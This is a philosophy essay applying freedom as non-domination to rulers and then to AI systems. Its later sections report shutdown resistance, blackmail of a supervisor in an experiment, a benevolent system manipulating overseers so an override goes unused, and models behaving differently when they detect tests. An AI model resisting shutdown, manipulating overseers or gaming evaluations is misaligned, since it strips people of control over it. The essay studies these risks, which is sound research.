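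Bryan (2021), in *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats*, accepts the conclusion that Gaus finds absurd. The general can launch the missiles whenever he likes, and only his lack of interest stops him. Some republicans, including Lovett in earlier work, would not count him as dominating anyone, because they think domination requires a social relationship in which people take account of each other. Bryan replies that people can depend on somebody without knowing it, as when someone secretly manipulates their options. Bryan's view is better for measuring influence, because a general who came to dislike the majority's new hospital could destroy it whether or not anyone knew he existed.

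Bryan uses such distant threats to diagnose weak institutions. The general's power shows that nobody keeps track of old weapons or enforces the law against private missiles. Countries with good missile defences may not be at his mercy. Bryan says the same about OPEC, the organization of oil-exporting countries, which could sharply raise prices for people who have no control over it. However, Bryan counts only intentional interference that threatens people's standing as citizens, and leaves out possibilities in which human psychology is very different or a society's culture suddenly changes beyond recognition.

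Like the fanatical ruler, though, a general who could destroy any country would give a republic and a dictatorship the same worst score. A better method would report his threat separately and then compare the two countries without him. Bryan worries that the protections needed to remove every such threat would leave citizens with fewer decisions to make. For example, a treaty that fixed the use of every old barracks would protect the decision from hostile rulers, but it would also reduce S to 0, since voters could no longer change the result.

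### Comparing the rules

Any rule for drawing D has to deal with the kind master, the general, the crowd of neighbours, and a ruler so gentle that cruelty is unthinkable to him.

Woodward's work on causation suggests including only changes that are close to the actual world. Sometimes closeness can be measured on a natural scale. If a driver hits ice at 60 miles an hour, hitting it at 55 is a smaller change than hitting it at 30. When there is no such scale, Woodward thinks a change seems more far-fetched if it is rare, if it would disrupt stable institutions, or if it adds something to the situation instead of removing something. If Billy has promised to throw a rock at a bottle, removing his promise seems a small change, whereas putting a steel barrier in front of the bottle seems a large one.

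These criteria give conflicting answers about the kind master. If he is reliably kind, cruelty from him would be rare, but it wouldn't disrupt any institution, because the law of slavery already permits it. His turn to cruelty could be described as losing his kindness, which removes something, or as acquiring a taste for cruelty, which adds something. The general raises the same difficulty. An attack by a crowd of strangers would be both rare and disruptive in a peaceful town, so the criteria exclude it. They probably exclude the gentle ruler's cruelty too, because it would take a change of character, not just a bad mood.

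Woodward's criteria don't settle which rulers to guard against, but that isn't a flaw, because he meant to describe how people judge causes. He also notes that the relevant changes vary with the subject. Economists care whether a generalization would survive a change in relative costs, but not whether it would survive surgery on consumers' brains. Woodward gives special weight to human choice, which is a reason to include the master's change of mind.

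List's approach to republican freedom suggests including every disposition that is possible under the same institutions. No law makes the master kind or the ruler gentle, so both could become cruel. The general is a harder case because his missiles are presumably illegal. A rule limited to lawful acts would exclude him, but it would also exclude every military coup. If "possible" means whatever could happen while institutions work as they now do, the rule includes the general, but it also includes any crowd too large for the police to stop. Because List lets everybody's preferences vary at once, the police may join that crowd, so the rule also includes the conspiracy in the fourth premise.

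Pettit's rule includes whatever the controller could come to want while his capacity stays the same. It covers the master and the general, who already have their powers, and the customers of the segregated café, but not strangers who could not coordinate. Whether it covers the gentle ruler's cruelty depends on why cruelty is unthinkable to him. As Simpson notes, Pettit makes an exception for an internal barrier that disables a person, as a phobia does. A ruler who would faint before he could give a cruel order is unable to give it even if he wants to, but one held back only by firm principles could give it if his principles changed, so his cruelty belongs in D. Even a phobia gives limited protection, because a master who can't bear to touch a whip may have a foreman who can, and his heir may not share the phobia.

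Ingham and Lovett add a restriction because even good laws can't stop everyone. Someone might want to imprison a housemate so badly that he would accept years in jail for it. Ingham and Lovett would leave out such a disposition if it is *ignorable*, meaning that nothing important would change if it became common knowledge that the person didn't have it. Common knowledge means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Housemates already behave as if neither would imprison the other, so making this common knowledge would change nothing. But if a slave learned that her owner would never bother to cross a hot lawn to have her punished, she could stop flattering him, so his harsher dispositions count.

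The case of a husband who has the legal power to keep his wife from working shows why common knowledge matters. She may be certain that he would never use this power, but employers who don't know him may not try to recruit her, so she may not bother to learn a trade. If his mildness were common knowledge, she and the employers would act differently, so the stricter dispositions he might have can't be ignored.

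This restriction goes wrong when everyone already trusts the powerful person. If a master's kindness is common knowledge, announcing it changes nothing, so his cruel dispositions become ignorable. Forty years of granted petitions might make a king's hostile dispositions ignorable too. Ingham and Lovett clearly mean to count a kind master as dominating, and in a real slave society people would rarely be so sure of his kindness. But a measure of secure influence shouldn't give a better score just because everyone trusts the ruler. The general's hostile dispositions also seem ignorable while his missiles are secret, but they would start to count once a newspaper reported the missiles and people began digging shelters.

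Jafarov and Huseynli (2022), in *Republican freedom, domination, and ignorability*, make a related objection. They imagine a wife who is terminally ill and so depressed that neither she nor anybody else cares whether her husband lets her leave the house. News that he would never lock her in would change nothing, but he still has the legal power to do it. They also argue that Ingham and Lovett haven't shown probability to be irrelevant. The working wife's husband may be certain not to interfere, but employers will probably turn her away, and a liberal can count that probability too. This is a fair point about the example, but the employers turn her away because of a power that her husband never uses, so even the liberal's figure partly reflects that power.

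| Rule for D | Kind master turns cruel | General turns hostile | Strangers combine | Gentle ruler turns cruel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely dispositions | Out | Out | Out | Out |
| Close to the actual world | Unclear | Unclear | Out | Probably out |
| Possible under the same institutions | In | In | In | In |
| Possible with the same capacity | In | In | Out | In, unless he is unable to be cruel |
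| Not ignorable | In, unless everyone is sure of him | Out while his missiles are secret | Out | In, unless everyone is sure of him |

Pettit's rule does best on these cases. It includes the reliably kind master without counting every stranger as a threat, and it doesn't depend on how much people trust their ruler. Its main drawback is that it also includes the general, which seems acceptable given what he could do.

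### How many officials would have to turn

Pettit's rule still has trouble with officials who could work together. A ruler, his judges and his army commander might easily form a capable team, and few institutions would survive if they all turned hostile. A pass-or-fail requirement would then reject nearly every state. *Domination and democratic legislation* (Ingham and Lovett, 2022) argues that any power to make laws creates some domination, even in a democracy, but that democratic procedures keep it as low as it can be while everyone is equally free. If some domination is unavoidable, it makes sense to ask how much there is.

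One simple answer, meant only as an illustration, is to count people. If every office-holder is well disposed at first, k is the smallest number who would have to turn hostile together to bring S below t. If t is 0.3, the petition has a k of 1, because a hostile ruler alone lowers S to −0.4. With the binding vote, a hostile ruler alone leaves S at 0.4, so he needs help to bring it below t.

Suppose he can defeat the vote either by persuading three of the five judges to annul it or by having the army commander close the courts. Counting him, the first method takes four people and the second takes two, so k is 2. If a new law requires 51 members of parliament to approve any use of the army at home, the second method takes 53 people. The first method now takes fewer people, so k rises to 4.

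| Institution | Easiest way to defeat it | k |
|---|---|---|
| Petition | Ruler | 1 |
| Vote, five judges, army free to act | Ruler and commander | 2 |
| Vote, nine judges, army free to act | Ruler and commander | 2 |
| Vote, five judges, parliament controls the army | Ruler and three judges | 4 |
| Vote, nine judges, parliament controls the army | Ruler and five judges | 6 |

All five institutions fail if D includes every combination of hostile officials, but the count still distinguishes them and helps identify useful reforms. Adding four judges raises k by 2, but only once parliament controls the army, because until then the commander can close the courts.

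The count starts with everyone well disposed so that an actual official's kindness can't improve the score. Simpson's slave gets a k of 2 whether or not one of his masters has already turned against him. If the count started from the masters' actual attitudes, k would be 1 when one master had already turned and 2 when none had, although the masters have the same powers in both cases.

A large k can mislead if the officials aren't independent. Five judges who owe their jobs to the ruler may all turn when he does. Officials also differ in how easily they can work together. A commander planning a coup, for example, risks betrayal by everyone he approaches. Simpson argues that people in stable countries underestimate how quickly crowds form where governments are weak, so even a k in the hundreds might offer little protection there. The count also leaves out how much each person would have to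 change, so a judge who needs only a small bribe counts the same as one who would have to abandon lifelong convictions.

It is also unclear whom to count. The commander can't close the courts without soldiers. If the soldiers would obey any order, they are part of his capacity, and counting them would make the courts look far safer than they are. If some might refuse, their dispositions matter too, and k should include the number of soldiers he would need to win over.

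### Separating goals from capacity

Soldiers also make it harder to change a ruler's goals while holding his capacity fixed, since an army that obeys a king because it likes him may desert if he turns cruel. Describing his capacity order by order largely removes this difficulty. If his soldiers would build a hospital on his orders but wouldn't fire on a crowd, he has the capacity to get the hospital built but not to have the crowd fired on, whether he is kind or cruel.

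A harder problem is that a ruler's goals affect how much power he builds up over time. A kind king who has spent ten years building hospitals has fewer soldiers than a hostile king would have recruited in that time. If we give today's king hostile goals and measure S tomorrow, we will therefore underestimate what he could do in ten years. Whoever specifies D also has to decide how long a hostile ruler would have to build up his power, and whether existing institutions would stop him. If he could replace judges as they retired, for example, he might control the court within ten years.

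People will disagree about these choices, and some will have a stake in the result. A king may sincerely believe that his own cruelty is unthinkable and leave it out of D. His opponents may include a ruler so terrible that any constitution they dislike will fail. Woodward suggests that stating exactly which changes one has in mind can partly resolve disagreements about what is far-fetched. People who can't agree on D may still agree about whether the vote would survive a hostile ruler, a dishonest court or both.

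The people who would have to live under the controller should have the most say over what goes into D. Their fears may be exaggerated, so others should be able to challenge what they include. But under Pettit's rule, a challenge must concern what the controller can do, not what he is like. "He has no army" is a good reason to leave out a ruler who would close the courts by force, whereas "he would never do that" is not. Someone has to judge these challenges, and if the king appoints the judge, his people are relying on his goodwill again.

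## Choosing which goals an AI system might have

If a ruler's kindness is no reason to leave a cruel ruler out of D, then an AI system's training seems to be no reason to leave a hostile system out. This creates a problem that doesn't arise for rulers. Suppose developers train a system to do what people ask, and it does so because deference is one of its goals. With other goals, the same system might stop deferring, and S(d) would then fall to 0 or below. This is true however well the developers trained it, so every aligned system seems to fail the requirement.

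### What else secures people's influence

S(d) describes the whole arrangement in which the system works, though the objection treats it as a grade for the system alone. Two cities might use the same deferential system to run their building programmes. In the first, the system controls the city's bank account and nobody can take that control back. In the second, elected officials control the payments and can hand the work to a simpler program within a day. S is 1 in both cities today. If the system's goals changed, people in the first city would lose their influence permanently, while people in the second would lose it for about a day. The requirement therefore rejects the first arrangement and accepts the second, although the system is equally well aligned in both.

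An aligned system is still better than a hostile one, just as a kind master is better than a cruel one. The requirement adds only that people should have a fallback that does not depend on the system's disposition. The requirement applies even to a system whose goal is to preserve human power, like the one Heitzig and Potham propose, because that goal is also part of its disposition.

Adding more AI systems may not provide a fallback if they are all copies of one model, because any mistake in the model's goals from training is present in every copy. If a majority of five such copies must approve every payment, people are no safer than with a single system, even though three copies would have to turn hostile before people lost control.

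Defenders of deferential systems can argue that goals fixed by training are more stable than a ruler's mood, because a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay the same until somebody changes them. This is a reason to worry less about a system turning against people overnight. But developers may be wrong about which goals training produced, and a stable wrong goal is worse than a passing mood. Varying the system's assumed goals allows for that mistake as well as for later change. Stability also gives power to whoever can retrain the system, so that person's disposition belongs on the list of things to vary.

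Philosophers disagree about whether a capable system would protect its own goals. Nick Bostrom's thesis of *instrumental convergence* holds that systems with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means, such as staying in operation and keeping the goals they have. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* tests the thesis with decision theory and finds a bias towards preserving desires, even randomly selected ones. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If so, people can't rely on a system's rationality to keep good goals in place. The bias Gallow finds, if it is real, would also protect bad goals from correction.

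Developers can try to train away a particular reason for resisting people. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who train small agents to collect coins on a grid without caring how long the game lasts. Such agents have no reason to prevent shutdown to gain time. Thorstad objects that this reduces performance, because the agents only sometimes press a button that extends the game from two steps to five, even if many more coins are available in the longer game. More importantly for the requirement, indifference to shutdown is again a disposition, so it can't be the only thing that secures people's influence.

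### All goals, or a symmetric family of them

The widest possible D contains every goal a system could have. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) make this idea precise in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their system moves between *states* by choosing actions, and a *reward function* gives each state a number. They ask which course of action would be best under most reward functions.

"Most" here refers to the reward functions produced by shuffling one reward function's numbers among the states in every possible way. Suppose a system can end up in one of four permanent states, one of which is shutdown, and the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 are assigned to them in some order. A system that maximises its long-run average reward will go to the state with reward 4. Shutdown has that reward in only six of the 24 possible assignments, so three quarters of the reward functions make avoiding shutdown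 optimal. The share grows with the number of other permanent states. In Pac-Man, for example, a player that dies is stuck with one final screen, while a player that survives can still reach thousands of outcomes.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that this count treats every shuffled version as equal, although some may be more likely in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Their conjecture that systems would gather resources at other agents' expense also goes beyond their theorems. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that avoiding shutdown leads a system to disempower humanity only if the system treats disempowerment as necessary for avoiding shutdown.

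Gallow's results show how much depends on how one assigns probability to goals. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are random. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, reports Gallow's conclusion that we shouldn't think Sia is more likely than not to choose what promotes her own survival. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow said that his assumptions about rationality were standard and that critics should object to his distribution of desires instead. He asked them to say which distribution they had in mind.

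The example with four permanent states shows why this is a fair demand. If each state is equally likely to be the system's favourite, the chance that it favours shutdown is a quarter. If "running" and "shut down" are instead equally likely to be its favourite, the chance is a half, even though only the description of its options has changed. An average of S(d) over goals also depends on how the options are described, but worst-case influence W doesn't.

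These figures also don't measure influence. A system that prefers shutdown and shuts itself down whatever people want gives them no more influence than one that never stops. Thorstad uses his dog to illustrate a related distinction. The dog prefers to eat things he finds on a walk but drops them when told to. Similarly, a system might prefer to keep running but stop when asked, and people would then have complete influence over it.

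Measuring S requires states that include what people asked for. Suppose people want the system either to run or to stop, and it can do either. This gives four states: it runs or stops when they want it to run, and it runs or stops when they want it to stop. There are again 24 ways to rank them.

| What the system does | Rankings | S |
|---|---|---|
| What people want | 6 | 1 |
| Always runs | 6 | 0 |
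| Always stops | 6 | 0 |
| The opposite of what people want | 6 | −1 |

The average is 0 and W is −1. If D contains this whole family, no system can get a good score through its goals, because every obedient ranking has a disobedient counterpart. People can still be secure if they can start and stop the system with a control it can't block or avoid, since S is then 1 under all 24 rankings. A symmetric D therefore makes the score depend entirely on capacity. This is close to what Pettit's rule requires of rulers, but a symmetric D gives the same score to two systems without such a control even if one is far more likely to obey.

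### Goals that fit the training

Developers have some evidence about a system's goals because they have seen how it behaves in training. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, use this evidence to narrow the set of possible goals to *training-compatible* ones, under which everything the trained system does in its training situations is the best thing to do.

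Several goals may pass this test. In the video game CoinRun, researchers rewarded a system for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. Its behaviour fitted two goals equally well: reaching the coin and reaching the end. When the researchers moved the coin, the system ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then put a system in a new situation where it can either shut down or carry on. They take any training-compatible goal under which shutting down is best, and swap the reward for being shut down with the reward for a state the system could keep returning to. In their model, the system is rewarded only once for being shut down but at every visit to the other state, so after the swap a sufficiently patient system does better by carrying on. The new goal fits the training just as well as the old one, because neither state occurred in training. If n states allow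 such a swap, every goal that favours shutdown has at least n counterparts that don't, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favour avoiding shutdown, or 90% when n is nine.

If 90% of goals have some property, the system has a 90% chance of having a goal with that property only if training picks among the compatible goals at random, with equal chances for all. Krakovna and Kramar list this as a simplifying assumption. They also assume that the system learns a goal at all and that it can't get from the new situation back to anything it saw in training. Thorstad disputes that all compatible goals are equally likely. Someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes won't steal an unattended albino snake, even if it is the first one he has seen. Similarly, he argues, current AI systems learn general features of situations, such as what theft is, and can apply them to new cases.

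Thorstad's criticism seems right about the probabilities. CoinRun shows that a system can also generalize from the wrong feature, but one game doesn't show how often that happens. The training-compatible set is too large for a worst-case test. For example, the goal "do what people ask until 2040, then ignore them" fits every training run before 2040. If D includes that goal, W is at most 0 for any system that people can't control by other means, and more training before 2040 wouldn't raise it. Training evidence is more useful for deciding which goals are likely than which are possible.

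### Small errors around the intended goal

A narrower D contains the goal the developers intended and goals slightly different from it. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) takes this approach to shutdown, examining how fragile an agent's non-resistance is. A game between a human and a robot shows that the size of an error in a goal can be a poor guide to how much the error affects people's influence.

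In *the off-switch game*, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, introduced, a robot wants to do what is best for a human but doesn't know exactly what she values. It has a plan worth U to her. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the plan and let her decide whether to switch it off. Its incentive to wait for her is

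Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0),

where E is the average by the robot's own estimate and π(U) is the probability that she lets the plan go ahead. The first term is the value of waiting and the second is the value of the better alternative. If she always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better if the robot thinks that U could be either positive or negative.

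Suppose a robot's plan is worth 10 if its overseer likes it and −20 if she doesn't, and the robot estimates a 20% chance that she won't. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If she never makes mistakes, waiting for her decision is worth 8, because she stops every bad plan. If she makes the wrong decision 5% of the time, waiting is worth 0.95 × 8 − 0.05 × 4 = 7.4, so the robot still waits.

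Now suppose the true figure is 20% but the robot's estimate is too low. Its goal is still to do what is best for her.

| Robot's estimate that she won't like the plan | Estimated value of acting | Estimated value of waiting | What it does | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.0 | 7.4 | Waits | 0.9 |
| 5% | 8.5 | 9.0 | Waits | 0.9 |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.4 | Acts | 0 |

S is 0.9 if the robot waits, because the plan goes ahead with probability 0.95 if she likes it and 0.05 if she doesn't. If the robot's estimate falls below about 2.6%, it stops waiting, S drops to 0, and the average value she actually gets drops from 7.4 to 4. Tests of robots with estimates of 20%, 10% and 5% would not reveal this drop. The robot's confidence affects how ready it is to act without her, so confidence is part of d and should vary along with the robot's goals.

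Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should make machines suitably uncertain about their objectives. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that, when people have limited rationality, a robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain. But deference isn't always desirable. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let her switch it off. A low S is a fault only if the people concerned ought to have a say.

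Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, replies that uncertainty protects people only if the designers get the robot's model right. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game.) In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1 to the human. A risky one is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on what she values. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function, so it values the risky action at 2 or 54 and takes it whatever she says. There is a 5% chance that the robot is faulty and the risky action is worth −50, which contributes −2.5 to the average. No outcome is worth more than 2, so she loses on average even if she gives the best possible instructions.

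Adding a shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no incentive to obey it. Carey says that, with a trivial change to the example, a mistaken prior (the robot's initial beliefs about what people value) would cause the same problem. If working robots always follow instructions and faulty ones never do, S averages 0.9, but people would still be better off without the robots. The average doesn't reflect how much is at stake when influence fails.

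Carey's alternative is to hard-code shutdown, so that the robot stops when told to, regardless of its reward function. People can then get 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. Hard-coding limits what the robot is able to do, just as a ruler who would faint before giving a cruel order is unable to give one. Designers then have to get only one small part of the system right, rather than everything the robot believes about human values. Hard-coded shutdown is also the clearest answer to the objection that the requirement condemns deferential systems, because a system that defers by choice can still have a shutdown mechanism that works whatever it chooses.

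The robot's goals may determine whether the mechanism ever operates. If the faulty robot can avoid the situations where the button works, it does so, and the loss returns. Designers might give it a reward for shutting down equal to what it expected to gain by continuing. In Carey's example, this works if avoiding the button leaves the robot slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding it brings even a trivial benefit.

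### Changing people's minds and leaving the system alone

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) propose a test that varies people's values instead of the system's goals. They define a system as *non-obstructive* if people would do at least as well with it as they would by shutting it down, even if they came to want something else and changed their instructions accordingly. The system's policy, its rule for what to do in each situation, stays the same.

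One example is a chatbot that may or may not be worth a user's time. One version doesn't manipulate the user and stops when asked. Another manipulates him into giving the wrong instruction and then does the opposite, so it stops exactly when stopping is good for him. Both serve his original values. But if he came to care only about having his instructions followed, the second chatbot would be worse for him than no chatbot, which makes it obstructive.

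Carey and Everitt prove that a system is non-obstructive across a specified range of changes of mind if and only if it shuts down whenever people tell it to and ensures that they are *vigilant*. People are vigilant if they ask for shutdown whenever continuing would be worse for them. The range includes only changes of mind that don't themselves make people less vigilant.

This test is similar to measuring S(d) at a single d. It checks whether the system would still serve people who wanted something different, so the manipulative chatbot fails. But a system that obeys only because of its present goals can pass, because the test doesn't check what policy the system would follow with other goals. Henry's kind master would also pass if he stepped aside whenever Henry asked.

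A system can also pass by making itself indispensable. If hospitals and power stations depend on it so heavily that shutting it down would leave people 100 units worse off, a system that leaves them 99 units worse off still does better than shutdown. Carey and Everitt rule this out with a stronger standard, *shutdown instructability*, which also requires that people can shut the system down without ending up worse off than an agreed neutral level. They define this standard by the system's behaviour too, which makes it easier to test because nobody has to inspect the system's internals. Checking for secure influence would require working out the policy the same system would follow under each goal in D, then applying the test to each policy.

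### A benign goal that leaves the override idle

Clark argues that a tester who fills D with hostile goals can't assume that benevolent ones are safe. A system whose goal really is human welfare can't achieve it by getting rid of people, but it may expect to achieve more if people never override its decisions. A goal of welfare alone doesn't forbid the system from making the power to override unusable in practice, even if people formally keep it.

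Interfering with people's judgement may harm them, and a welfare goal would count that harm. Clark's main argument is that it would count very little. The people who can override the system, such as its operators and regulators, are a tiny part of the population whose welfare it promotes. Let ρ be their share of that population, and let μ be the share of an overseer's own welfare that manipulation destroys, which is at most 1. Let N be the system's net gain from making the override idle, after costs and risks, as a fraction of the most its goal could achieve. The harm to overseers is enough to deter the system only if

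N ≤ μρ.

Clark guesses that about 20,000 people in the world's leading AI laboratories and their regulators hold the override. In a world of 8.1 billion people, ρ is then about 2.5 in a million. Deterring a gain of 0.1% would require about 8 million people to hold the override, roughly 400 times as many. In a town of 10,000 people where 200 residents oversee the system, ρ is 0.02, and the goal could deter gains of up to 2%. These figures also assume that the most the goal could achieve equals the total welfare of the population, which Clark stipulates without evidence.

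The argument needs three further conditions:

- The goal adds up individual welfare. If it treats people's autonomy as a rule that the system must never break, manipulating even one overseer violates it.
- Only the manipulated overseers lose welfare. If living under an uncontrollable power harms everyone subject to it, as Pettit's view of freedom implies, the harm grows with the population and the small share of overseers no longer matters. Manipulating the public as well as the overseers would also do much more harm.
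- The system gives its overseers no credit for correcting mistakes, either in its goal or in how it pursues that goal. If it expects them to catch its errors, it has a reason to keep the override in working order.

Even if all three hold, the incentive doesn't lead to interference when the system would lose more than it gains by interfering. Clark accepts that the argument establishes the direction of an incentive but not its size, so it doesn't predict what any real system will do.

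The last condition is the most doubtful. A system that sees no value in correction is like the robot that put the chance of a bad plan at 1%, and a well-designed system might never be that confident. But the argument is still a good reason to include benevolent goals in D, because S(d) could be near 0 under a system that looks after everybody's welfare and intends no harm.

Clark also distinguishes between reasons an override might go unused. People who stop intervening because they have an accurate view of the system and approve of what it does still have their influence, but those who stop because the system has distorted what they know have lost it. This agrees with the rule that S(d) should vary what people would want if they had accurate information.

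### Experiments with trained models

These arguments all concern idealized systems, so the behavior of real models matters. Thorstad describes an experiment from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) in which researchers gave the model Claude 4 access to fictional emails. The model could infer from them that a supervisor planned to shut it down and that he was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Thorstad accepts that this showed a leading model of the time could resist shutdown in at least one situation, but he thinks it is far from showing that future systems would resist when their actions threatened a catastrophe.

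Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment, which Thorstad also describes. They gave thirteen models a list of mathematics problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over everything else reduced its rate to 2%.

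The differences give a rough estimate of S for those models if the outcome is whether the model keeps working. The simple instruction lowered the rate at which the model kept working by at least 86 percentage points for GPT-5 and o3, but by no more than 23 for Grok 4. These figures estimate responses to an instruction, and the first condition didn't tell the models that anyone wanted them to continue. The wording also mattered, since Google DeepMind researchers found that resistance disappeared in three leading models when the instructions explained how to comply, or when the models learned that a more capable system would replace them. Thorstad adds that the task involved no serious harm and that most of the remaining resistance came from a single model.

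Schlatter and colleagues varied the instructions but not the models' goals, so their results measure S only for the dispositions those models already had. To test the requirement, researchers would need to give one model several goals, including some that conflict with what its operators want. For each goal, they would measure S by running trials in which the operators want one outcome and trials in which the operators want the other, keeping the model's tools and permissions the same. A rate of blackmail or resistance from only one of these sets of trials would not be enough to measure S.

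The easiest way to assign a goal is to write it in the model's instructions. But a model that pursues a goal because its instructions say to is still disposed to follow instructions. If its operators then tell it to stop, the test may show only which instruction it prioritizes. Retraining the model to pursue a different goal changes it more thoroughly, but may also alter what it can do.

A model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. Suppose a model always does what its operators want when it recognizes a test, so S is 1, but S is only 0.2 when it doesn't. If it recognizes 70% of the tests, researchers will measure an average S of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76. In real use, if it never mistakes its work for a test, S is 0.2. Running more of the same tests would make the estimate of 0.76 more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 0.2.

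The error may also differ from one goal to another. A model with a hostile goal has more to gain from spotting a test than a helpful one, so the scores could be most misleading for hostile goals, which are the most important to measure. Researchers could separately analyse trials in which a model's written reasoning mentions a test, but a model may recognize a test without writing that down. Tests of outside controls are less prone to this problem. Officials in the second city can check whether they are able to cut off the system's payments and transfer its work to the simpler program, and the result doesn't depend on the system's good behaviour unless the system can interfere with the controls.
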